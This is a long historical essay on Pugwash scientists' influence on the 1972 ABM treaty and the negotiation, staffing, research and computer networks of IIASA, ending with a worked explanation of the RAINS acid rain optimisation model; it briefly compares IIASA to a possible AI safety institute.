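Soviet scientists later credited American physicists with helping to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile and would provoke an arms race. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2013) describes a letter that a group of them sent to the Federation of American Scientists in 1983, recalling this influence. They wrote because President Reagan had just announced a new missile defence programme, and they wanted to know whether the Americans had changed their minds. They had reason to flatter the Americans, but some of the Americans had been there and could have recognised a false account.

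Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, puts more emphasis on Washington. He describes the American arms control experts as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how a problem works and what to do about it. They developed their theory in the United States, in places such as a Harvard-MIT seminar whose members included Wiesner, Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy. The American government adopted the theory, and the experts helped to work out negotiating positions, methods of verification and conditions for leaving a treaty. They also passed their ideas to the Soviet Union. If Adler is right, Pugwash spread an idea that the American government already supported. Martin likewise finds no sign that anyone at Pugwash invented the argument against missile defence. Metta Spencer, in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, agrees that during the Cold War the West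 influenced the East more than the reverse.

The argument also reached Moscow by other routes. Soviet experts could read it in American journals. McNamara put it to Kosygin in person, and Jeremy Stone, who later ran the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty. American negotiators would have repeated it at the formal talks in any case.

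Soviet leaders had their own reasons to sign. Missile defence was expensive, and they had already spent heavily to catch up with the American arsenal. By about 1970 they were close to parity, so the two countries could negotiate as equals. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Kosygin both wanted an agreement that would improve relations with Washington. Reconnaissance satellites could photograph the large radars and launchers that a missile defence needs, so neither country had to admit inspectors. Disagreement over inspections had earlier prevented a complete test ban.

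How much Pugwash influenced the 1972 treaty depends largely on whether Soviet leaders still believed in their own interceptors. If their advisers had told them that the technology did not work, they gave up very little and could have signed without accepting any theory about arms races. If they were still hopeful, something must have persuaded them to give up a weapon they wanted, and the scientists' argument is the best candidate. Martin considers the two possibilities about equally likely, so there is perhaps an even chance that Pugwash mattered a great deal. This is weaker than Evangelista's conclusion but still a lot for a series of private meetings. Martin also doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race directly, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. The treaty's main benefit was probably to make later agreements easier.

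Many American officials in the 1960s suspected that the meetings mostly served Soviet propaganda. Moscow did hope to use them that way, and its diplomats in Geneva turned both the black boxes and Wiesner's remarks against the West. But the Soviet scientists who attended also reported Western arguments back to Moscow. Officials in both capitals tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, according to Physics Today's review of *Unarmed Forces*. The political scientist Kubbig (1998), who used previously neglected sources, values the conferences as a place for communication but finds clear limits to what they achieved.

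More documents may not settle the matter, because archives rarely show why a leader changed his mind, even when they can show who attended a meeting, what an official wrote down and what a scientist told the Academy. Evangelista said in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to Spencer's notes, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Hardly any surviving record shows a Pugwash scientist arguing against missile defence directly to a member of the leadership. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because such advice was secret and often spoken. The American files have gaps too. Historians have found no record of what Kennedy and his senior advisers said when they met the day after the January 1963 talks ended.

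### When an idea moved

The Soviet government included the black boxes in its negotiating position three months after six scientists proposed them at a conference in London. The scientists had described a particular device, so diplomats could argue about how many to install and where. Artsimovich, one of the signatories, ran the Soviet fusion programme and was likely to be heard in Moscow. Khrushchev also wanted a test ban that would let in as few foreigners as possible. The American signatories had less standing with their own government. Kennedy pointed out to Khrushchev that they had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist.

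The argument against missile defence was just as precise, and Millionshchikov was at least as well connected, yet eight years passed before the treaty. In 1967 Kosygin could repeat the argument accurately but still rejected it, because his government was not yet looking for a reason to limit its defences. By the early 1970s it wanted an agreement. Its scientists probably could not have created that wish, but they had spent years explaining why this agreement made sense and could give the government a reason to sign.

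Even with good connections and good timing, the negotiators could not learn how many earthquakes a sealed station would identify until someone installed the instruments and took measurements. The seismologists had lost their chance to plan that work together in 1960, and American and Soviet scientists did not set up stations near each other's test sites until the 1980s.

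## The bargain that created IIASA, 1966 to 1972

The negotiations over IIASA lasted six years and continued despite the Vietnam War, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and Britain's expulsion of about a hundred Soviet diplomats. The plan for joint seismic research, by contrast, collapsed within weeks of one failed summit. McDonald reconstructed the IIASA negotiations from documents and interviews. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard professor who advised the American side throughout and became IIASA's first director, described them in a 1992 talk at the institute. His account is livelier, but McDonald's documents show that Raiffa sometimes misremembered events.

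McGeorge Bundy was the first American negotiator. Dzhermen Gvishiani negotiated for the Soviets, and Solly Zuckerman, the British scientific adviser, chaired the planning. After Richard Nixon became president in 1969, Bundy and Henry Kissinger agreed that having a Democrat sign on its behalf would embarrass a Republican administration, so Philip Handler, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, took over from Bundy.

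### East Germany

Moscow wanted Western governments to recognise East Germany, and an institute with both German states as equal members could look like recognition. In June 1966 President Johnson was ready to propose the institute in a speech to Austrian businessmen. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, feared the proposal would undercut the policy of non-recognition, and Johnson postponed it.

Bundy and Gvishiani tried to avoid the question of East German participation, but it came up at the first planning meeting, at the University of Sussex in June 1968. The organisers had invited West Germans but no East Germans. Zuckerman hinted that Gvishiani could include an East German in his own team, which Zuckerman had cleared with the West German foreign ministry. At the last moment the Soviets, Poles and East Germans cabled that they would not come because of renewed tension over Berlin.

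Those who came discussed starting without the Soviets. According to Raiffa, they decided that nobody would take such an institute seriously, went home thinking the project was dead, and heard nothing from Gvishiani until November. But McDonald found that Gvishiani had written to Bundy in July to stress Soviet interest. In October, two months after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Gvishiani met Zuckerman in Rome and said the East German issue had been exaggerated.

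The negotiators settled the matter in Vienna that December by agreeing that the institute would be nongovernmental, which let an East German academy sit beside a West German research society. István Kiss and Ferenc Rabár, who prepared Hungary's later entry, list the founding bodies in *Új nemzetközi kutatóközpont* ("A new international research centre"). The Soviet Union, the United States, Poland and East Germany joined through their academies, and West Germany through the Max Planck Society. Czechoslovakia, France, Canada and Japan set up special committees. Each member had to represent its country's scholars, a rule still in force when IIASA's *Governance* described the charter in 2018. The charter's preamble, reprinted in IIASA (2016), presents this arrangement as a principle, stating that co-operation between national institutions "promotes co-operation between nations".

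Raiffa admitted that nobody was quite sure what "nongovernmental" meant, since governments were going to pay. The National Science Foundation, a government agency, gave the American money to the National Academy of Sciences, which was not a government agency. When four of the negotiators met in London in December 1970, they called the meeting "completely informal and unofficial", though each then confirmed for the record that he had authority to negotiate for his government.

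In Moscow, the legal form also kept the Foreign Ministry largely out of the project, which gave Gvishiani more room to bargain and later made it easier for good Soviet scientists to take part. By the end, the form may no longer have been strictly necessary to admit East Germany. The two German states recognised each other eleven weeks after the signing, and Gvishiani recalled Chancellor Willy Brandt saying afterwards that he would have accepted East Germany even in an intergovernmental institute. But the negotiators had to choose the form in 1968, before Brandt became chancellor.

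### Posts, powers and language

In the summer of 1969 Bundy, Zuckerman and others went to Moscow for talks. By Raiffa's account, the talks achieved little until a few of them went for a walk in the woods with Gvishiani and reached an understanding that the chairman of the institute's Council would come from the Soviet Union, the director would be an American, the working language would be English and the site would be in Britain. Zuckerman's written summary left out the posts and the site. Charles Maechling, the lawyer on Handler's team, later said that nobody had told Handler about this agreement, but that the team had expected the posts to be divided that way anyway.

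Dividing the posts was easier than it looks because the two governments wanted different things from the institute's management. The Soviets wanted a strong Council, on which the member organisations would sit, while the Americans wanted a director who could hire and act without asking permission. Each side took the post whose powers it hoped to enlarge, and they spent the next three years arguing about which powers belonged to which post.

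The negotiators argued most about staff. Eastern drafts proposed national quotas and gave each country's organisation a strong say in which of its citizens the institute could recruit. The Western countries wanted the director to decide alone. Under the final charter, the Council set the broad areas of research and the director chose the staff. Two modest quotas remained: two-thirds of the researchers had to come from member countries, and each member was entitled to at least one researcher from among its own nominees. The Soviets held out longest over the selection of research project leaders and gave way only in the last months. McDonald thinks personality mattered here, because Gvishiani had by then decided he could work with Raiffa.

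Both sides kept to the division of posts. SourceWatch's *International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis* shows that Gvishiani chaired the Council until 1987 and another Soviet academician until 1992, while the first two directors, Raiffa and Roger Levien, were Americans. Kiss and Rabár report that the Council elected an East German and a Frenchman as its first vice-chairmen, which gave East Germany a post it could publicize at home.

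Gvishiani himself had suggested making English the only official language. At the first Council meeting he said that, in his experience, more international initiatives had failed over language than for any other reason. The Canadian delegate, Rennie Whitehead, wrote that when a Soviet member then began speaking in Russian, Gvishiani stopped him after one sentence and asked him to try English. When the French member started in French, Gvishiani told him that if the Russians could manage English, surely he could. A Western chairman would have had much more trouble insisting on English.

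### Methods, applications and the subject they left out

The Soviets wanted the institute to concentrate on methods, such as the forecasting techniques they hoped to use in economic planning. Gvishiani also argued that methods were safer, because touching less on politics would make another Sussex less likely. Western scientists thought an institute that never applied its methods to real problems would not be worth having. The negotiators repeatedly announced that they agreed and then found that they did not. In the end they included both methods and applications. The research strategy that the Council approved in November 1973 had three groups working on methods, including mathematics and computer science, and six on applications, among them energy, water, cities and ecology.

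The negotiators also had trouble describing the institute's subject. The working title after Sussex referred to "problems common to advanced industrialized societies". The Soviets, who had missed that meeting, objected to "advanced" and to "common problems", and Eastern Europeans would have preferred "cybernetics". Raiffa says he proposed "applied systems analysis" because nobody would know what it meant, which would leave the institute free to decide. But the US State Department had become attached to "advanced societies" and threatened to withhold money if the charter dropped the phrase. After six months the two sides agreed on a mandate to study the "problems of modern societies", as quoted in Busterud's *IIASA and the Policy Maker* (1977). French foreign ministry lawyers who checked the charter underlined "modern societies" and asked what it meant, and persuading them that it could stay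 took another three months.

McDonald considers the early agreement to avoid military subjects essential, though easy to overlook. The closest the negotiators came to a dispute about sensitive technology was in May 1970, when the Soviets gave Handler a "Confidential Annex", for his eyes only, hinting that they might not join unless the institute was exempt from the American embargo on selling computers to the Soviet Union. The Americans chose not to take the hint seriously, and the Soviets did not press it. The Soviets could let the matter drop because the institute had plenty to do without the most restricted machines. An AI safety institute could not avoid the issue so easily, because it would need the kind of computing hardware that governments now control.

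### Dues and votes

The financial formula dates from 1970, when the negotiators expected eight founders and a budget of $3 million a year. The United States and the Soviet Union would each pay a third, or $1 million. Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Poland and East Germany would divide the last third equally, at about $167,000 each.

The negotiators had considered charging each country according to its national income or science budget. East Germany and Poland would have paid less that way, but they preferred equal shares, which were clear and stable and gave them equal standing with the Western members. East Germany insisted on paying exactly what West Germany paid. The Soviets surprised the Americans by offering to match their contribution in convertible currency, which the institute could spend in the West, unlike roubles. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*,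 from early 1971, reports that leading members of Congress had reacted well to the project, particularly when they heard that the Soviets would match the American payment.

By 1972 there were twelve founders. The United States had insisted on inviting Japan. Zuckerman asked why not Canada or Australia as well, so the negotiators invited all three, and Australia declined. To keep the balance between East and West, they added Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Raiffa says that the newcomers had to pay the same as the original six smaller members, so Bulgaria paid as much as Japan. If the ten smaller members had instead split the original third of the budget, each would have owed only $100,000. Levien, who wrote RAND's early plan for the institute, confirms Raiffa's account in his slides, *Science + Diplomacy and the creation of IIASA*, which put each smaller member's dues at about a sixth of a superpower's.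 On the 1970 figures, ten payments of about $167,000 bring the total to nearly $3.7 million, of which the two superpowers together paid about 55 per cent instead of two-thirds.

Raiffa remembered the American share as $2 million a year, but he was probably thinking of a later period. Rogers's memorandum mentions $1 million for the first year. McDonald gives the Soviet dues for 1982 as $1.92 million, and Levien says that dues had by then risen by 60 per cent, the most the charter allowed. If both are right, each superpower started at about $1.2 million.

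The voting rule had to stop either bloc from outvoting the other. In 1970 both sides accepted a four-fifths majority. With eight founders, this meant seven votes, so any two members could have blocked a decision. In October 1971 the negotiators changed the rule to a simple majority of the Council, as long as three-quarters of the founders were in favour. With twelve founders, nine would have to agree, so neither the seven Western founders nor the five Eastern ones could pass a decision without votes from the other bloc. Without the founders' clause, the West could have won every vote by seven to five. The clause also meant that the East would keep its veto however many Western or neutral countries joined later, which McDonald considers critical.

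He does not give the fraction in the charter that the founders signed, and says only that East and West both had a veto in 1972. Raiffa recalled a narrower arrangement, with ordinary majority voting except on key issues, where the Soviets "would essentially have veto power". If the 1971 draft survived, the Soviet Union had no veto of its own. It needed three of its four allies, and could normally count on them. The United States also needed three, but was less sure of getting them, because West Germany had sided with the Eastern countries over the site in 1971. The rule would therefore have favored the Soviet Union.

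In practice the Council hardly ever voted. Raiffa could remember only one real vote, on where to put the institute. The members settled everything else by talking until they had a text they could all sign.

### Why the institute went to Laxenburg

In 1969 Bundy's team asked American academics whether they would work at the institute and where they would like it to be. Those who answered ranked Vienna very low. McDonald cites only four of these replies, but European officials had already told Bundy in 1967 that they doubted Vienna or any other neutral city had enough good researchers and libraries nearby. The American negotiators therefore argued for London or Paris for several years.

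The Soviets did not require a neutral host, since they had accepted Britain, a NATO member, in 1969. By May 1970 they were pressing for Vienna. They cited its neutrality, along with its closeness to the Soviet bloc, low cost of living, cultural attractions and infrequent strikes, the international organisations already there, and the Austrian government's offer of buildings and tax relief. Raiffa thought Britain lost its chance when it expelled the Soviet diplomats and relations froze. The expulsions can't have helped, but the Soviets already preferred Vienna by then.

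By October 1971 only Austria and France were still competing to host the institute. The French offered a historic building at Fontainebleau that NATO commanders had vacated. Raiffa asked whether the institute could put up blackboards, install computers and make a library there, but was told that everything had to stay as it was. The estimated cost of renovation also kept rising, and in early 1972 the French withdrew the offer and proposed building a new institute in Lyon or Marseille instead.

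Tax was the decisive difficulty. Austria could exempt the institute and its staff from taxes and customs duties without involving other governments, but France needed an international agreement to do the same. The Americans would not sign one that included East Germany. The French suggested that Poland and Italy could sign a treaty and everyone else could benefit from it. The Americans agreed, but the West Germans refused because even this would imply recognition of East Germany. According to Raiffa, the French then offered the West Germans better terms in some trade talks, and they relented.

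According to McDonald, Gvishiani and Handler had privately almost agreed on Vienna by March 1972. They kept this quiet to preserve their bargaining position and to give the French every chance to make a better offer. The competition helped them, because Austria improved its terms, promising to restore the palace at Laxenburg and pay for the work. Laxenburg won a divided vote in London in September. McDonald's date for the vote comes from the minutes, though Raiffa places it in October. Raiffa also says that the French ambassador went to the White House two or three days before the vote to ask for a postponement.

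The Americans accepted the Austrian site even though some of their scientists had more serious objections to it than its libraries. A survey by the National Academy of Sciences found opinion fairly evenly divided between Austria and France, but many who preferred France said they would not go to Austria at all. Some, mainly Jewish scientists, were worried about anti-Semitism there. Raiffa still came to think that Austria had clearly been the right choice, and he says that even the French agreed years later. Austria had no founding vote. Enzlberger-Vaughan notes in *Another world is possible* that the Austrian Academy of Sciences joined in 1973 as the thirteenth member.

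Austria's neutrality made it easy to accept, and IIASA has since made that neutrality part of how it presents itself. But in the negotiations, neutrality seems to have mattered less than the money and the tax exemption, and the exemption mattered so much only because of East Germany.

### How the agreement held together

McDonald concludes that the negotiators succeeded less because they wanted the same things than because they wanted different things that were compatible. His clearest example is the division of posts. He also cites the balance between methods and applications, and the institute's appeal to scientists, since Westerners wanted insight into the East while Easterners wanted the chance to travel and live in the West. He thinks symmetry still helps sell an agreement at home, and the two superpowers' equal dues helped sell this one in Congress.

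Complementary interests explain the posts and the research programme better than the rest of the bargain. Bonn and Moscow had opposing interests over East Germany, and the nongovernmental form worked because each could describe it differently. Interests also conflicted over the site, because only one country could have it. Choosing it took longer than settling any other question and led to the only real vote.

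McDonald thinks political backing counted most at the start and scientific promise counted most at the end. He bases the first point partly on the Glassboro summit of June 1967, where Kosygin and Johnson spoke briefly about the institute. He believes the project might have survived without the summit, but that the goodwill it created helped greatly. The scientific promise also took preparation. Bundy's team had drawn leading American academics into the planning partly in the hope of recruiting them, and in the summer of 1972, before the institute legally existed, Raiffa was touring European capitals to sign up researchers. Politics still mattered in the last months, when governments were lobbying one another over the site.

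The two superpowers also kept more control than the list of founders suggests. Bundy and Gvishiani had both wanted other countries to join and make the institute more stable. But Rindzevičiūtė found that Moscow drew up the list of Eastern members itself and revealed it only very late, and that Soviet officials filed the papers under relations with the United States.

A few well-connected people had put the bargain together, and it was hard to hand over to anyone else. Raiffa said the American side had made a "terrible error" in assuming it could start with a modest contribution and easily raise it later, because the people who had created the institute lost power and their successors felt no obligation to it. McDonald makes a similar criticism of the national member organisations. The negotiators had defended their countries' interests, found compromises and promoted the institute at home,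 but they gave little thought to whether an academy or a committee could do all of this once they had gone.

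## How IIASA hired, published and chose its research

The charter let IIASA's director choose the staff, but when Howard Raiffa took the post in 1972 he had no building, no employees and no way of judging most Eastern candidates. By Rindzevičiūtė's count, the institute had a staff of fifty in 1974 and a hundred by 1980. They were recruited to Laxenburg in very different ways.

### Two routes to Laxenburg

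Raiffa recruited his best-known Westerners through one another. The economist Tjalling Koopmans agreed to come because the mathematician George Dantzig had promised to. Dantzig was eager to work with Alan Manne, an energy economist, who would come if Koopmans was there and also wanted to ski in the Alps. All three helped the ecologist Buzz Holling, whose project modelled how the spruce budworm, an insect pest, spreads through North American forests. According to McDonald, Holling thought the project also depended on the students and younger colleagues he, Dantzig and others brought with them. When Koopmans won a Nobel prize in 1975, he gave a third of his award to set up a fellowship at IIASA in Dantzig's name.

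Soviet scientists often had no say in whether they went to IIASA. One told Rindzevičiūtė that he had never thought of applying, and that the state committee for science and technology, where Gvishiani was a deputy chairman, summoned him. After about six months of argument, the Soviets had agreed to submit lists of nominees from which the director could choose. If he wanted nobody on a list, they would extend it. Raiffa could therefore turn people down but had no official way to ask for specific people. Instead, he mentioned names to Gvishiani in conversation, for instance on walks in the woods. Gvishiani never said yes or no, but some of the names later appeared on the official lists. By the time Raiffa left in 1975, the Soviets had stopped restricting him to a list, and he and his successor, Roger Levien, began to request people by name.

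The quality of Soviet researchers remained a problem. In the early years IIASA's managers complained that many were poorly qualified, and in the early 1980s they still found too many narrowly trained or weak in English. McDonald is more positive and thinks governments gradually learned not to send unqualified people, who did not last and brought little useful knowledge home. But Soviet institute directors still had good reason to keep their best staff. Levien invited directors to Laxenburg to show them what their institutes might gain in contacts, invitations and travel. Some Soviet visitors were outstanding, among them the economist Leonid Kantorovich, who shared the 1975 Nobel prize with Koopmans.

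Raiffa put all researchers on fixed-term contracts, usually for one or two years. He doubted that good Westerners would move to Austria permanently, and he would have had to match every permanent Western appointment with an Eastern one. Short contracts also limited the harm from a bad hire. The Soviets pressed for a minimum of two years, until several of their own appointments went so badly that Gvishiani accepted less. The short contracts probably reduced continuity somewhat. At the Sussex meeting in 1968, the Harvard economist Robert Dorfman had predicted that an institute of visitors would be a stimulating place to spend a couple of years, but not a great research centre with a style of its own.

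### Equal salaries, unequal pay

IIASA paid everyone on the same salary scale, which followed pay in France, Italy and West Germany. The salaries were higher than British or Eastern European researchers earned at home, but lower than Americans did. The US National Academy of Sciences therefore used government money to top up the salaries of selected Americans, and West Germany and Japan had similar schemes.

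Soviet researchers had to hand over part of their salaries to their embassy. One recalled giving up about half, another about 70 per cent. Rindzevičiūtė sees this as a way for the Soviet state to recover some of its dues, which were as high as the American ones. Western colleagues noticed that the Soviets almost never joined them on skiing trips or at restaurants.

Eastern researchers still valued the posts highly. Life in Austria gave them more freedom, a chance to travel and a good library with unlimited photocopying. One staff member said you could always find a visiting Soviet scholar at the copying machine. Westerners came mainly for the research, and some found collaborators they would not have met at home. The American economist Brian Arthur wanted to show how small chance events can decide which of two competing technologies takes over a market. None of the American colleagues he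 asked could help with the mathematics, but the two Ukrainian mathematicians who shared his office could.

### What the institute would study

Before settling on a programme, Raiffa toured the members' capitals and asked what each wanted. No project had everyone's support, so he assembled a portfolio with something for each member. He recalled that everybody thought a small institute should have only three or four projects. They compromised on seven or eight, some of which he then quietly neglected. Levien later reorganised the work into four standing research areas and two large programmes that cut across them, one on energy and one on food and agriculture.

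Many people doubted that governments would leave the researchers alone. The applied projects therefore dealt with long-range problems, which seemed less likely to provoke interference. If governments interfered anyway, the institute could focus on its work on methods for a while. Some Eastern Europeans had hoped IIASA would act as a consultant on their own problems. Raiffa agreed to some of this work, as long as it also included new research.

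It was hard to predict which subjects would cause trouble. In 1972 the Soviets were unwilling to include drugs, policing or nutrition, but were enthusiastic about alcoholism and genetics. The Americans wanted a project on population. Gvishiani thought it was a terrific subject but felt he could not defend it in Moscow, because it was "a capitalist problem, not a communist problem", so Raiffa dropped it. Three years later, Soviet reviewers complained that IIASA was doing nothing on population. Raiffa and Gvishiani laughed, and added it to the new project on food and agriculture. Council members usually settled such questions in private before the formal session, and the staff left long breaks in the timetable to allow this.

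In 1974, while governments were negotiating the Law of the Sea, a set of international rules for using the oceans, Raiffa proposed inviting people interested in the talks to spend the summer at Laxenburg. IIASA's scientists would build models for them, for example of the economics of mining manganese nodules, which are lumps of metal ore on the deep seabed. The Council rejected the idea as too political, even though Raiffa wasn't asking for a formal project. Rindzevičiūtė finds that IIASA at first preferred "universal" problems, such as rubbish collection, which every city has and can solve for itself. From the late 1970s it took up more "global" problems, which countries have to solve together. Twenty years after the Council rejected Raiffa's idea, according to McDonald, its support for research on international negotiations was almost taken for granted.

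The ban on military work was firmer. In 1975 Thomas Brown, who worked for a subsidiary of an American defence company, proposed a group at IIASA to model how the Soviet Union and the United States responded to each other's strategic moves, hoping to help each side predict the other. James Bigelow replied for IIASA that the institute would "utterly refuse" to take on the project, however feasible it was. Brown's project would have applied IIASA's way of working to Pugwash's subject, much as an AI safety institute would have to do.

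### Publication and secret data

At first the Eastern members and Japan wanted their national member organisations to approve publications in advance, which would probably have been slow and could have let a member hold back findings it disliked. The members agreed instead that publications would carry a disclaimer. McDonald's history, which IIASA reissued in 1999, has a disclaimer that its views "do not necessarily represent those of the Institute, its National Member Organizations" or other supporters. A government could therefore tolerate a paper without endorsing it, much as it could tolerate what a scientist said at Pugwash in a personal capacity. Raiffa also argued that researchers should be free to publish their own work wherever they liked. IIASA would check only the studies it issued as its own, and the Council would not act as a review board.

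Researchers still chose their words carefully. When a British scholar who wanted to study risk was thinking of raising the subject in Moscow, a Russian colleague warned him not to talk about the sociology of science there. He could discuss hazardous waste as a technical question of where best to put the site.

A liberal publication rule was little help when the Soviet government kept the underlying figures secret. Wolf Häfele, recruited by West Germany's Max Planck Society, led the energy programme, which needed data on Soviet fuel and power. Its researchers made estimates with Russian colleagues, and two team members, from East Germany and Prague, took these to Moscow. If the experts there called a number unrealistic, the team revised it until the response improved. One participant said that the Soviets gave them "not the data, but feedback". This method put Eastern and Western figures into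 a single model, but anyone outside Moscow would have had little to check the Soviet figures against.

### Two signatures on every cheque

Every institute cheque needed signatures from both Raiffa and his Soviet deputy, Alexander Letov. Letov was often in Moscow while Raiffa was in Massachusetts, and Raiffa recalled that a cheque for $50 could take three weeks, if it came at all.

With Bundy's help, Raiffa obtained a $300,000 discretionary fund from the Ford Foundation. He could spend it first and ask the Council for approval afterwards, so its reviews no longer delayed him. The Council always approved and repaid the fund from the institute's budget. He used some of the money to build tennis courts, partly to secure land that IIASA was not sure of keeping. He also ignored advice to hire experienced international administrators and picked young novices, who he thought would create less bureaucracy.

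### Computers and telephone lines

In 1969 the Soviet government gave up developing its own computer system and decided to copy IBM's. Gvishiani and Viktor Glushkov, the leading Soviet computer scientist, wanted the new institute to have the best machines possible, and American caution disappointed them. The Council kept the equipment modest, partly to discourage spying. In 1975 IIASA had one minicomputer, with eight terminals. For heavier calculations, researchers used computers elsewhere, including one in Frankfurt and another at Vienna's Technical University. American rules on exporting equipment and re-exporting it to another country also covered machines at IIASA, though McDonald suggests that it took until the 1980s to clarify how they applied.

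A researcher in one bloc could use a computer in the other over a data link, without anyone shipping a machine. *The IIASA Data Communication Network* (Butrimenko, Sexton and Dashko, 1975) set out plans to connect computer centres in the member countries. By early 1975 IIASA was already experimenting with a line to the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. That institute had a British computer, which it had obtained despite the embargo because the British had lobbied for the sale.

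Monoskop's *IIASANET*, a chronology of the planned computer network, records that representatives of 19 institutions met in Budapest in April 1976 and that 12 of the institutions committed to taking part. They chose a Hungarian operating system and agreed that each centre should send a researcher to Laxenburg to work on the shared protocols, the rules the computers would use to exchange data. In July 1977 IIASA held a four-day teleconference with groups in California, Poland and the Soviet Union, although the scientists in Kiev had to take part by telex.

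By 1979 the plan for a permanent network had stalled, mainly for practical reasons. The lines were slow, IIASA could not afford better ones, and the national telephone authorities had little interest in carrying data. By one account, only two main dial-up lines ran from Austria to the East, and they were mostly busy with ordinary calls.

Individual connections did survive. *Promotion of East-West Computer Communication in IIASA's International Environment*, by Bakonyi, Kiss and colleagues, describes a gateway that gave IIASA access to about 200 computers on American commercial networks, as well as machines in Budapest and Moscow. István Sebestyén, who worked at IIASA from 1978 to 1984, wrote in *Experimental and Operational East-West Computer Connections* that the connections mainly served the institute's own research. IIASA (2018), introducing a talk by Sebestyén, calls them the first permanent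 computer network connections for science between East and West. If so, they became permanent only after the early experiments, since none of the links was permanent in 1976. IIASA rearranged its international connections in the 1980s, partly because of American security concerns, which by then apparently covered who could reach a computer as well as who owned it.

### Weak members and too little training

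Raiffa and Levien were less pleased with the national member organisations than with progress at Laxenburg. They had hoped that each member would promote IIASA's research at home and have influence with its government and scientists. Some did better than others, but McDonald thinks that as a group they fell far short. Most members got their money from another body, often a finance ministry, so by 1977 there were 34 organisations that believed they had authority over the institute. The ministries often cared more about benefits at home than about scientific progress. Britain's Royal Society regularly complained that IIASA published too little in the specialised journals its fellows preferred. Committees created for IIASA were often no better suited to the job and tended to have less influence at home. The director and his research leaders often had to publicise results and raise extra money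 themselves.

Many of the founders, particularly the Eastern Europeans, had also wanted IIASA to train people. It did little of this in its first decade, and Raiffa later put training high on the list of things he would do differently. The exception was the Young Scientists Summer Program, which Levien started in 1977 so that young researchers from different countries and disciplines could work together at Laxenburg. It grew from ten participants to more than fifty by the late 1990s and helped IIASA find future staff. The programme celebrated its fortieth anniversary in the summer of 2017 (IIASA 2017).

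## What IIASA's research achieved

IIASA's founders agreed early on that the institute would have to succeed as science. Two of its best-known projects were a model of acid rain, which European diplomats used in their negotiations, and a much larger study of world energy, which is remembered mainly for a dispute about its methods. Both used linear programming, a standard technique for finding the cheapest way to stay within a set of limits.

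### How the acid rain model worked

Power stations and factories that burn coal and oil release sulphur dioxide, which wind can carry across several borders before it falls and acidifies lakes and soils. Governments from both blocs signed a convention on this kind of pollution in Geneva in 1979. In Helsinki in 1985, many of them promised to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent. A uniform cut was simple to specify, but it did not account for what each country would have to pay or where its sulphur landed.

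IIASA's Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model, or RAINS, accounted for both. Analysts first estimate each country's emissions by multiplying the amount of each fuel burned by the sulphur it releases per unit, then subtracting what filters and other equipment remove. Next they list ways of cutting emissions further, such as switching to low-sulphur oil or fitting scrubbers to power stations, and rank them from cheapest to most expensive. This gives each country a cost curve, which gets steeper as the cheap options run out.

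The analysts then work out where the sulphur falls. They divide Europe into a grid and use a weather model to estimate how much of each country's emissions comes down in each square. These fractions are called transfer coefficients. If country *i* emits *Eᵢ* and the fraction *aᵢⱼ* of this falls in square *j*, total deposition there is

*Dⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼEᵢ + bⱼ*

where *bⱼ* is sulphur from natural or untraceable sources. Ecologists supply the last ingredient, the critical load. This is the most acid an ecosystem can receive without significant long-term damage, as far as anyone knows. Thin soil on granite can bear much less than soil rich in lime.

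Negotiators choose a target *Tⱼ* for each square, which may be the critical load or something less strict. The computer then solves this problem:

minimise *Σᵢ Cᵢ(Eᵢ)*

subject to *Σᵢ aᵢⱼEᵢ + bⱼ ≤ Tⱼ* for every square *j*, and *Lᵢ ≤ Eᵢ ≤ Uᵢ* for every country *i*

*Cᵢ(Eᵢ)* is what country *i* pays to cut its emissions to *Eᵢ*. *Uᵢ* is what the country would emit without further measures, and *Lᵢ* is the lowest emission level that available technology allows.

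An invented example with two countries, A and B, shows what the optimisation does. The wind blows mostly from A to B. Emissions are in thousands of tonnes of sulphur, and none comes from natural sources.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions before any cuts | 100 | 100 |
| Share that falls on A's lakes | 20% | 5% |
| Share that falls on B's forest | 30% | 20% |
| Cheap cuts | first 60, at $1 million each | first 40, at $2 million each |
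| Expensive cuts | next 20, at $4 million each | next 30, at $5 million each |

The forest receives 30 units from A and 20 from B, 50 in all. Suppose it can tolerate only 10. Even if both countries made every possible cut, it would still receive 12, so they agree to close 60 per cent of the gap between 50 and 10. The forest's target is therefore 26. The lakes receive 25 and can tolerate 15, so the same rule gives them a target of 19.

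Reducing deposition on the forest by one unit costs about $3.3 million with A's cheap cuts (1 ÷ 0.3), $10 million with B's cheap cuts (2 ÷ 0.2) and $13.3 million with A's expensive ones (4 ÷ 0.3). The cheapest plan therefore uses all 60 of A's cheap cuts, which reduce deposition on the forest by 18 units, and 30 of B's, which reduce it by the other 6. Deposition on the lakes drops to 11.5, well below their target, so no further cuts are needed there. The plan costs $120 million.

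To reach the same forest target with a uniform cut, each country would have to remove 48 units, at a total cost of $168 million. The cheapest plan saves $48 million overall. It lowers B's cost from $120 million to $60 million but raises A's from $48 million to $60 million. The calculation doesn't determine whether B should compensate A.

### The Oslo protocol

By August 1986 IIASA's researchers had added the cost curves and the optimisation to RAINS. European governments turned to RAINS when they needed to replace the Helsinki agreement, which was due to expire. In June 1992 a task force under the 1979 convention discussed eleven RAINS scenarios for cutting sulphur emissions.

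Like the two invented countries, parts of Europe could not get deposition down to the critical load with any feasible set of cuts. The negotiators therefore worked from a scenario that closed 60 per cent of the gap between 1990 deposition and the critical loads. The protocol that governments signed in Oslo in June 1994 gave each country its own ceiling instead of a common percentage. Governments bargained over their ceilings and deadlines rather than simply adopting the computed results.

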